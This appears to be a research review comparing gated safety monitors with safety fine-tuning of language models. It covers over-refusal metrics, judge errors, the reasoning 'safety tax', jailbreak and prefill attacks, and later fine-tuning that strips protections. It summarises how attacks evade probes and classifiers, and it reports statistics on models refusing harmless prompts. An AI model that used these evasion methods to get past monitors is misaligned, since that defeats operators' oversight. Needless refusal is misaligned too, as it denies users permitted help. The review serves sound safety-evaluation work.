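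Suppose a gated system gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests and refuses 6% of harmless ones. A strongly fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 3% and refuses 15%, so the gated system seems to offer a better trade-off. But if a more lightly fine-tuned model scores 5% on both measures, it beats the gated system on each, and a tester who trained only the strong version would miss this.

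Comparing a curve with single points can also be unfair. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that decides whether an agent should act, ask the user or refuse. For each of 18 competitors, the model made fewer errors of both kinds at some threshold. But each competitor had one fixed setting, while the model could use a different threshold in each comparison.

For gates that only stop an answer, plotting a full curve across thresholds takes little extra computation. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) points out that a stopped output is identical to the beginning of the unprotected one if both use the same random draws. The tester can therefore run the generator once without the gate and calculate the result at every threshold. A gate that rewrites the answer needs new text after each activation, but the text before the first activation can be reused.

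The tester should draw the curve for several datasets. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the effect of changing a filter's threshold depended strongly on the set of harmful prompts, and the results on AdvBench alone made the filter look less sensitive to the threshold than it was.

### Tuning data and the mix of prompts

Testers should choose thresholds, windows and training strengths on one set of prompts and report results on another. SafeRI did not do this, and neither did SAFETY SENTRY, which chose its balanced threshold of 0.68 on the test set. Testers should also pick the best of several fine-tuning runs without using the test set, and give both approaches a similar tuning budget.

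A single score that combines harmful and harmless prompts depends on how many of each the test contains. For XSTest, Shen and colleagues calculate a combined error rate,

$$E = \frac{250}{450}\,R + \frac{200}{450}\,C$$

where $R$ is the share of harmless prompts refused and $C$ is the share of harmful prompts fully answered. Suppose fine-tuning raises $R$ from 5% to 15% and lowers $C$ from 20% to 5%. The combined error falls from 11.7% to 10.6%, although needless refusals have tripled. If only 1% of a service's requests were harmful, the same change would raise the combined error from about 5% to 15%. Reporting $R$ and $C$ separately avoids the problem. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this by calculating over-refusal from the 250 harmless prompts alone.

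XSTest is also becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. In the Door-in-the-Face tests, six recent commercial models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer test.

### Sampling error

If a system refuses 10% of 250 harmless prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{250}} \approx 0.019$$

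or 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends almost 4 points in each direction. If a second system refuses 14% of a different 250 prompts, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.9, and chance could easily explain it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both systems the same prompts and analysing the differences prompt by prompt. If only the second system refuses $u$ of the $n$ prompts and only the first refuses $v$, the standard error of the difference is

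$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the second system refuses the same 25 prompts as the first and ten more. The standard error is then 1.2 points, so the difference of 4 points is strong evidence. If $u$ is 18 and $v$ is 8, the difference is still 4 points, but the standard error is 2.0 and the evidence is borderline. This method is especially useful for a gate that only stops answers, because with the same random draws such a gate can add refusals but can't remove any.

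Very low false-alarm rates are hard to estimate precisely from a small test. One false alarm in 250 prompts gives a rate of 0.4%, like that of Zhang and colleagues' probe, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.2%. If the true rate were 2.2%, a gate would interrupt more than five times as many harmless answers as it would at 0.4%.

Sampling answers at random adds further variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons on ability tests, this variation was usually larger than the variation between questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps, though it can't make up for having too few questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

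Many papers leave out these calculations. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Errors by the judge

Most tests use a language model to label the answers. Harmfulness and refusal need separate labels because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains, a harmfulness judge correctly labels a needless refusal "safe" and so misses the over-refusal. Searching for refusal phrases at the start of an answer can overcount refusals. In the Door-in-the-Face tests, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who read the answers found 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. The method would also miss refusals that a gated system made halfway through an answer.

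A tester can correct for a judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula, which for harmful answers becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge flags, $q_1$ is the share of truly harmful answers it flags, and $q_0$ is the share of safe answers it passes. Human labels on a sample of answers provide estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$.

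The correction can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers and 4% of the gated system's are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both. It wrongly flags 2% of the base model's safe answers but 10% of the gated system's. The judge then flags 10.8% of the base model's answers and 13.2% of the gated system's, so the safer system looks worse. Correcting both with the base model's error rates gives 10.0% and 12.7%, which widens the false gap. Using each system's own error rates recovers the true rates of 10% and 4%.

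This kind of mismatch is plausible for gated systems. In a blind check of 500 answers for *SARSteer* (2025), a steering method for models that process audio, the judge wrongly flagged 43 safe answers. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, as a redirected answer might. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of reversal between two models on a test of factual knowledge and reasoning. The judge's accuracy differed between the models, and applying the same correction to both favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

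Human reviewers should label a sample of answers from each system without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which system wrote each answer. Ma and colleagues' reviewers agreed with the judge on all 100 answers they checked, but they could see its labels. Even with blind reviewers, agreement on all 100 answers would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

Jailbreaks make answers harder to judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, most of them responses to attacks, and rated 5,205 harmless. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other safety judges did little better than chance. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, so the judges' accuracy on all answers should be higher. The study didn't test answers from defended models.

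Missing verdicts can also distort results. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the judge refused to score two of six safety questions for every model, and the original report didn't mention this. In *Safety for Whom?*, the software counted any unreadable verdict as a non-refusal. Testers should report how many answers received no valid verdict.

### Attackers who know about the gate

An attack designed for the base model may fail against a gated system only because the attacker didn't plan for the gate. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) notes that an attacker who knows about a monitor could begin with harmless text or delay the harmful part until after a check. A fair test lets attackers adapt separately to the gated system and the fine-tuned model, with equal knowledge of each and the same number of attempts.

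An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten attempts will produce at least one 26% of the time. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers as harmful. People should check the flagged answers before the tester counts them as successes.

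### A checklist for reading a paper

- Do the results include the base model, the same module always on, and a fine-tuned model trained for constant use?
- Did the fine-tuned model get as much tuning as the gate, and do the results cover several thresholds and training strengths?
- Does over-refusal include every refusal the user sees, or only those the gate adds?
- Are harmful and harmless prompts scored separately?
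- Did the developers choose the settings on data outside the final test?
- Is the difference large compared with its standard error, calculated on the same prompts?
- Did people check the judge blind, on answers from each system, and how many answers had no verdict?
- How much harmful text appears before the gate acts, including when harm starts late?
- Did attackers know about the defence, and how many attempts did they have?

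## What safe answers lose under each approach

A safety change can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. In the most direct comparison so far, a gated system kept nearly all of the base model's ability, while two always-on alternatives lost much of it. Other researchers have fine-tuned models for safety with far smaller losses, so this comparison doesn't establish how much ability a model must lose under an always-on change.

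### SafeRI against two always-on alternatives

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues took four models that accept both images and text and compared four versions of each: the base model, the gated system, the model with the gated system's adapter left on throughout, and a model trained with DPO. They generated all answers at temperature zero.

Three of the five safety tests (SPA-VL, AdvBench and HADES) contain only harmful requests, and in HADES, part of the harmful intent is in the images. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful. MSSBench pairs requests with a safe or an unsafe picture, and the model should help only when the picture is safe. MMBench and BLINK test general ability with multiple-choice questions about images, and MM-Vet tests it with open-ended ones.

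The table gives the average scores, where higher is better. The column without XSTest is recalculated from the individual results.

| Model | Version | Safety | Safety without XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 86.56 | 85.6 | 67.85 |
| | Gated | 88.88 | 88.5 | 67.64 |
| | Adapter always on | 89.41 | 91.4 | 60.44 |
| | DPO | 88.85 | 89.3 | 44.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Base | 87.57 | 86.9 | 66.32 |
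| | Gated | 88.28 | 88.1 | 64.85 |
| | Adapter always on | 87.83 | 89.8 | 57.17 |
| | DPO | 84.17 | 85.9 | 48.54 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base | 86.54 | 86.2 | 61.05 |
| | Gated | 87.70 | 87.3 | 62.21 |
| | Adapter always on | 84.68 | 88.5 | 44.82 |
| | DPO | 83.18 | 85.3 | 40.30 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | Base | 83.49 | 82.0 | 59.45 |
| | Gated | 84.27 | 84.0 | 58.93 |
| | Adapter always on | 85.64 | 86.8 | 54.84 |
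| | DPO | 86.74 | 87.2 | 45.81 |

On the 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter lowered general ability by 7.4 points when always on and by 0.2 points when gated. Gating also avoided 84% of the loss on the 4-billion-parameter model and 89% on the Llama model. On the smallest model, general ability fell 16 points with the always-on adapter and rose one point with the gated one. SafeSwitch, which gates extra output weights in text-only models, showed the same pattern.

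A safety method can reduce a model's general ability even if it leaves the weights unchanged. Ma and colleagues tested three other methods that act while the 9-billion-parameter model generates its answer. With one of them, SafeProbing, the model reached a safety average of 88.07, but its general average fell to 57.23, lower than with the always-on adapter.

### How much protection the gate gives up

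The safety average includes XSTest, which penalizes refusals of harmless prompts, so the average partly measures usefulness. Without XSTest, the always-on adapter was safer than the gate on all four models. The gate achieved between 41% and 49% of the adapter's safety gain. On the Llama model, both always-on methods had higher safety averages than the gate even with XSTest included.

Most of the gap on the 9-billion-parameter model comes from MSSBench, where the always-on adapter scored 66.12 and the gated system 56.92. The score $A$ is the average accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures. If $u$ is the share of unsafe cases in which the model correctly holds back, and $s$ is the share of safe cases in which it wrongly does so, then

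$$A = \frac{u + (1 - s)}{2}, \qquad u - s = 2A - 1$$

A model that always refused would score 50, and so would one that never refused. The base model's 52.33 means it refused only 5 percentage points more often for unsafe pictures than for safe ones. The difference was 14 points with the gate and 32 with the adapter always on. The always-on adapter therefore distinguished better between safe and unsafe pictures, and more frequent refusals alone can't explain its lead. The gate may have done worse because the danger here lies in the picture, so an answer can be unsuitable from the start without containing any words the monitor would flag.

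The gate did better on plainly harmful requests. The SPA-VL scores for the 9-billion-parameter model are consistent with a test of 265 requests in which the base model gave 12 harmful answers, the gated system gave two, and the model with the adapter always on gave none. The gate's improvement from 95.47 to 99.25 is then about ten answers. If the gate corrected ten answers and made no safe answer harmful, the 3.8-point gain has a standard error of 1.2 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of two answers between the gate and the always-on adapter could easily be due to chance.

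The XSTest scores need more caution because Ma and colleagues may have scored the gated system on a different selection of prompts than the one used for the always-on adapter and DPO. The full test has 450 prompts, but none of the four gated scores (90.50, 89.00, 89.50 and 85.50) is a possible percentage of 450, while all four are possible with 200 prompts. Six of the eight scores for the always-on adapter and DPO are possible with 450 prompts but not with 200.

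XSTest contains 200 harmful prompts. If those made up the selection, the gated scores would not measure over-refusal. The 9-billion-parameter base model also scores 90.50, which again fits only 200 prompts, so its score is probably comparable with the gated score, and the two are identical. The always-on adapter's 81.33 corresponds to 84 errors in 450 prompts. If all of them were needless refusals, the adapter would have refused 34% of the harmless prompts, but the combined score doesn't separate needless refusals from answers to harmful prompts.

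### Uneven changes and false activations

With gating, scores on some individual tests changed more than the averages did. The 2-billion-parameter model gained 9.0 points on MMBench but lost 4.6 on MM-Vet and 0.9 on BLINK. If its MMBench score had stayed the same, its general average would have fallen by 1.8 points instead of rising by 1.2.

A safety adapter has no obvious way to improve answers to harmless picture questions. At temperature zero, the gated system should give the same answer as the base model whenever the gate stays closed. A 9-point change therefore implies that the gate opened on at least 9% of the MMBench questions, or that the two runs differed in some other way, such as how the software extracted the chosen option. The adapter never affects the first token, so the gate could not have changed the answer if the model had replied with a single letter.

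Much of the always-on adapter's loss was on MM-Vet, which needs written answers. Its MM-Vet scores fell 9 to 17 points across the four models, while its BLINK scores stayed within two points of the base model's. An operator whose service mostly produces short classifications might therefore lose less than the averages suggest.

The gated 9-billion-parameter model lost 0.21 points in general ability, which is well within the variation between training runs. Across three runs of the 2-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.54 points for general ability and 0.35 for safety. Moving the larger model's adapter from the middle five layers to the last five also made no clear difference. The safety gain was the same, and the loss in general ability was 0.12 points. The gated system differs from the always-on alternatives by 7 and 23 points, which is much more than this variation could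 explain, although Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs of those alternatives.

Ma and colleagues judged between 3.87% and 7.95% of the gate's first activations to be false, depending on the model and test. For the 2-billion-parameter model on SPA-VL, the share was 5.66%, and another category had 3.40%. These percentages match 15 and 9 out of 265, the smallest total that fits both. If they are shares of activations, as Ma and colleagues describe them, the gate opened on all 265 answers in the test. The base model alone gave harmful answers to eight of the requests, so 257 of the activations would have been unnecessary in the strict sense that the answer would have been safe without them.

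If the percentages are instead shares of all answers, they don't show how often the gate opened. Either way, Ma and colleagues do not report how often the gate opened on MMBench, MM-Vet or BLINK. Those rates would be a better guide to ordinary use.

### A DPO baseline that lost 23 points

The largest contrast is with DPO, which lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's general ability by 23 points. The model's scores fell by 25 points on MMBench, 30 on MM-Vet and 13 on BLINK. Ma and colleagues don't report the settings for DPO, such as the learning rate, the strength of the limit on drift ($\beta$), or whether the training data included ordinary conversations.

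The safety results also suggest a problem with the training. After DPO, the 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 47 of the 520 AdvBench requests, up from 2, but gave none on SPA-VL or HADES. A model that becomes less safe on plain written requests after safety training has probably learned something too specific to the training data or suffered general damage.

*SPA-VL* (2024), which introduced the dataset that Ma and colleagues relabelled, reports a much smaller loss of ability from DPO. The training made LLaVA-1.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model, much safer, with no significant decline on common tests of image understanding. A newer model may have more ability to lose, but this result shows that safety training on such data does not have to do so much damage.

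Evidence from text-only models is similar, though the size of the loss differs widely between base models. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained two models with DPO on safety preferences. Across seven general tests, the average loss was 0.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 4.7 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The Qwen model's small loss is less impressive because attack success on one set of harmful requests, HarmBench, rose from 13.8% to 18.3%.

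Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. DPO lowered a Qwen2.5 model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 63.2, and raised its safety score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, from 44.8 to 63.6. The same procedure raised a Llama 3.1 model's StrongREJECT score from 56.6 to 97.7 but lowered its IFEval score from 67.3 to 41.2. DPO can therefore cause losses as large as those in the SafeRI comparison, at least on one test, but it doesn't always.

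### Training that avoids the conflict

Sun, Zhang and colleagues' own method removes the part of each safety update that would affect a small sample of general examples. After DPO with this method, the Llama model scored 63.8 on IFEval, compared with 41.2 without it, but its StrongREJECT score was 85.9 instead of 97.7. Like the gate, the method preserved ordinary ability but reduced protection somewhat.

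Mixing in 10,000 general examples also preserved the IFEval score, at 64.5, but left the StrongREJECT score at 57.3, almost where it began. Adding ordinary data therefore may not preserve both instruction following and safety, because it can dilute the safety training until little of its effect remains.

Niu and colleagues restrict the updates in another way. They pass 1,000 ordinary examples through the base model and collect the inputs to a weight matrix as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then allow only changes $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ that satisfy, approximately,

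$$\Delta K = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta)K = WK$$

The layer then gives the same outputs as before for those examples, but its outputs for other prompts can change. AlphaSteer uses the same kind of projection to protect harmless prompts when it steers hidden states, while this method applies the restriction during training.

With reinforcement learning under this restriction, the Qwen model's attack success on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its average across the seven general tests rose by 0.2 points. The Llama model's attack success fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and its general average fell by 0.6 points. Neither average fell by anything close to 23 points. However, all seven of Niu and colleagues' safety tests measure harmful answers, so they don't show how many harmless requests the models began to refuse.

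### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that safety training can badly damage this ability. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with one of two kinds of safe response.

| Training | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
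|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or safety training with longer reasoning (SafeChain) | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy below its level before the reasoning training. Training on the examples with longer reasoning reduced accuracy less but left more harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as inevitable, noting that even the better methods leave a slight loss.

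Later work shows that at least the large losses are avoidable. The always-on adapters in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* largely preserved reasoning, although they were trained on the same short refusals. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough. The paper's explanation is that refusing requires changing only a few directions, while full fine-tuning also changes many others that reasoning depends on.

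In a simplified linear model, the paper derives a limit on the damage to the original ability:

$$\text{damage} \leq C\,\frac{\Delta r}{d}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the amount by which the adapter's rank exceeds what the safety task needs, $d$ measures how many directions the original ability is spread over, and $C$ is a constant. Under this theory, full fine-tuning does damage of at least $C$. If the adapter's rank is 4 too high, the limit is about 3% of $C$ when $d$ is 118.5 and 26% when $d$ is 15.5. The theory therefore predicts that adapters will protect complex abilities better than simple ones. Consistent with this, the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off on a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on following instructions, but that model was also much smaller, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

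The source of the safety examples matters too. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the safety tax to examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, while maintaining safety. Reasoning also suffered more when the examples differed more from the model's own output. An earlier result from Huang, Hu and colleagues hinted at this. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on a science test after training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model. But the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the loss may have been small partly because the training changed the model so little.

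*AdvChain* (2025) trains models on reasoning that starts to go wrong and then corrects itself. Two models' scores in mathematics and coding stayed within about two points of the originals. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine rewards for safe reasoning with a correction that applies when safety training conflicts with reasoning. If $g_s$ is the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning, training uses

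$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

When the two gradients agree, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Suppose $g_r$ is $(0, 1)$ and $g_s$ is $(3, -1)$. The second number in $g_s$ would undo progress in reasoning, so the formula replaces $g_s$ with $(3, 0)$. This prevents a conflict only for small steps and only on the reasoning examples in the training data. On three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points.

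Small changes like these are hard to interpret. The AIME 2024 mathematics test has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves its score by 3.3 points. The recipes are good evidence that a loss of 7 or 30 points is avoidable, but they don't rule out an unavoidable loss of one or two points.

### Over-refusal after safety training

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still refuse too often. Sun, Liu and colleagues' reasoning scores for the 7-billion-parameter model appear to come from a version trained without harmless prompts, since the safety scores are identical. That version refused 42% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 3% before safety training. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the training data reduced refusals to 10%, while the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. On FalseReject, a harder set of harmless prompts, the version trained with the added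 prompts still refused 39%, compared with 8% for the original model, even though those prompts came from the same collection.

Other safety-training methods produced similar increases in refusals. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The original model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the version trained with SafePATH refused 41.2% and the one trained with STAR-1 refused 36.4%.

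The increase depends heavily on the recipe and the base model. *STAR-S* (2026) tested some of the same recipes on two 14-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Test | Before safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek 7B | 1.6 | not tested | 36.4 | not tested |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 0 | 30 | 61 |
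| *STAR-S*, DeepSeek 14B | 10.4 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| *STAR-S*, Qwen3 14B | 4.4 | 2.4 | 13.2 | 19.2 |

STAR-1 raised over-refusal by about 35 points in one test and 4 in another. The tests differ in model size and probably in how they identify refusals, so the table doesn't show which difference explains the gap. STAR-S's own recipe reduced over-refusal from 10.4% to 9.6% on the DeepSeek model but raised it from 4.4% to 12.8% on Qwen3.

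SafeChain reduced over-refusal in every test where it appears, but it gave little protection. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised the average safety score only from 51.7 to 59.3, while STAR-1 reached 94.3. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that SafeChain's protection was limited. Another recipe, R2D, refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method balanced the two better but still caused noticeable over-refusal in some settings.

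Combining low over-refusal with strong protection is therefore harder than achieving either alone, but the intent-aware training described earlier reduced both over-refusal and successful attacks. The results for SafePATH and STAR-1 show the damage a carelessly chosen fine-tuning recipe can do, and they poorly represent fine-tuning in general.

SafeRI's results show that when an always-on alternative substantially harms safe answers, gating avoids most of that harm but gives up some protection. They do not show that every fine-tuned model causes such harm, because Ma and colleagues compared the gate with an adapter designed for occasional use and a DPO model that had lost a third of its general score. A stronger test would compare the gate with the same base model trained by a method such as Niu and colleagues'.

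## Deployment: attacks, later fine-tuning and running costs

Once a system is in use, people attack it, customers may fine-tune the model for their own purposes, and every check takes computing power. Gates that stop an answer have resisted many attacks that get past safety fine-tuning, and one gate kept working after later training had removed most of the model's own protection. Both advantages depend on the operator controlling the servers. The strongest evidence from commercial services is for gates that block help with a few dangerous subjects, used on models that already have safety training.

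### Answers that begin with harmful text

Some attacks place harmful text at the start of the answer, so that the model continues it without first having a chance to refuse. Zhang and colleagues used these attacks to compare Any-Depth Alignment with deep alignment, which fine-tunes a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. They took long harmful answers from a model they had trained to comply, and gave each system the first part of one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each system refused or raised a flag after 500 tokens, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the base model.

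| System | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Deep alignment | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Any-Depth Alignment without a probe | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model | 94.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate guard model | 99.6 | 98.0 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Any-Depth Alignment with a probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

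Deep alignment seems to protect less well beyond the lengths used in training. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens, and the deeply aligned Gemma 2 model still refused about 90% of the time at that length. The probe's detection rate stayed close to 100% for openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

The scoring favours the probe. A flag counts as a refusal at once, while the deeply aligned model has to write a standard refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens. Refusing later, or continuing harmlessly without such a phrase, counts as a failure. The probe also has an easier task, since it only has to recognise 500 tokens of harmful text. Granite Guardian, which reads only the text, did nearly as well as the probe. Most of the advantage over deep alignment therefore seems to come from having a separate check, whether or not it reads hidden states.

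This weakness extends beyond small open models. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time when its answer began with 100 harmful tokens. With the version of Any-Depth Alignment that needs no probe, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. However, an attacker needs a way to write the start of the answer, which an operator can choose not to offer.

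### Automated jailbreaks

An attacker who controls only the prompt has to get the model to write the harmful opening itself. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2 against four automated attacks of this kind. On average, more than half of the attempts succeeded against the base model, but 2% did when the probe checked the answer every 25 tokens. Deep alignment gave little protection against some of the attacks, one of which succeeded 94% of the time against the deeply aligned model and 92% of the time against the base model.

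ProbGuard makes its decision after ten tokens. Huang and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with six attacks and two sets of 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average without a defence, but with ProbGuard no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on either set. Of the 1,200 attempts, 9 succeeded against ProbGuard and 29 against Llama Guard 3, the best of ten alternatives.

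A rate of 1% here is one success in 100 requests, so the true rate for any single attack could be as high as about 5%. Huang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts alongside these results. This is a more serious gap, because a gate that stopped every answer after ten tokens would also have let no attack succeed.

SafeRI did far worse against PAIR, an automated attack that Ma and colleagues ran on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell only from 20.00% to 19.38% after one attempt, and from 25.31% to 24.06% after ten. These percentages fit a test of 320 requests, which would mean two fewer successes after one attempt and four fewer after ten, and chance could easily explain such small differences.

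### Why similar gates give such different results

Suppose a share $A$ of attacks succeeds against the base model. The gate opens in time on a share $d$ of these, and the intervention makes a share $e$ of those answers safe. If the gate never turns a safe answer into a harmful one, the remaining success rate is

$$A' = A\,(1 - d\,e)$$

The product $de$ was about 98% for ProbGuard and 3% for SafeRI. When a gate stops the answer, $e$ is 1, because nothing harmful can follow. SafeRI's adapter instead has to write a safe continuation, and the base model may take over again after eight tokens. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the gate opened during the attack, so either detection or correction could have failed.

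The monitors were also trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on conversations that included jailbreaks, while SafeRI's was trained on questions about images, with only one position labelled positive in each unsafe answer. Ma and colleagues chose their threshold partly to preserve general ability, whereas Huang and colleagues chose ProbGuard's to maximise F1 on a safety dataset, without accounting for ordinary traffic.

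Attacks that get past a stronger base model may be harder to detect. On HarmBench, PAIR succeeded 57% of the time against the undefended Qwen3 model tested by Huang and colleagues, but at most 25% of the time against the newer Qwen3.5 model tested by Ma and colleagues. The newer model probably already stopped many of the easy cases. An attack that searches for weaknesses in the gated system is also a harder test than prompts prepared against the base model.

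A gate's miss rate can vary widely between types of attack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a probe trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of prompts in which another model had disguised such a request. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the test includes attacks designed to get past the gate.

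### What later fine-tuning removes

Companies often fine-tune a model again on their own data. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects both kinds of protection by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before this training, the deeply aligned Gemma 2 model refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Fifty training steps reduced that to about 10%. The probe still detected more than 99% of the harmful answers after 1,000 steps.

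A customer's training can't change the probe's weights, but it can change the hidden states the probe reads. In this experiment, those states still distinguished harmful from harmless text after the model had stopped refusing. Training on harmful answers did more damage, but the probe still detected about 90% of harmful answers from Gemma 2 and nearly all of those from Llama 2.

These experiments used rank-32 adapters and one learning rate. More extensive training could change the hidden states enough to make the probe unreliable. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also protect the model's own refusals by mixing safety examples into each customer's training data or repeating the safety training afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' results show how fragile deep alignment is without such protection.

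They also concern only detection. SafeRI's adapter would have to steer a model whose weights had changed since the adapter was trained, and it might not work even if the probe still does. Changed hidden states don't affect a monitor that reads only text. However, if the monitor forecasts future risk, it may underestimate that risk after fine-tuning makes the model more willing to continue a harmful answer.

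### Gates on published weights

The probe keeps its advantage after fine-tuning only if someone runs it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the model can disable or remove the checks. They recommend the method for services whose operator controls the software that runs the model.

A company that hosts a model can put any gate it likes between the model and its users, but once the weights are public, each person who runs a copy decides whether to use a gate. The same model can move from the first situation to the second. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

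Safety fine-tuning does come with the published weights, but a determined attacker can remove it through further training, and the Alpaca experiment suggests that a well-meaning customer may do so by accident. Neither approach stops someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers.

A company that hosts a published model can still add its own gate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) cites cyber-misuse monitors that the company Goodfire built for Kimi K3. Such a gate protects the host's own service but not other copies of the model.

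Controlling the servers doesn't prevent every kind of misuse, either. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes research in which people fine-tuned open models on harmless answers from guarded frontier models, which closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. Neither a gate that looks for harmful answers nor training the guarded model to refuse harmful requests would prevent this, because each answer is harmless.

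### Constitutional Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules. The original system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

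Testers later found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful to a classifier that read it without the other. These attacks could also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. A less capable model gives less dangerous help, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

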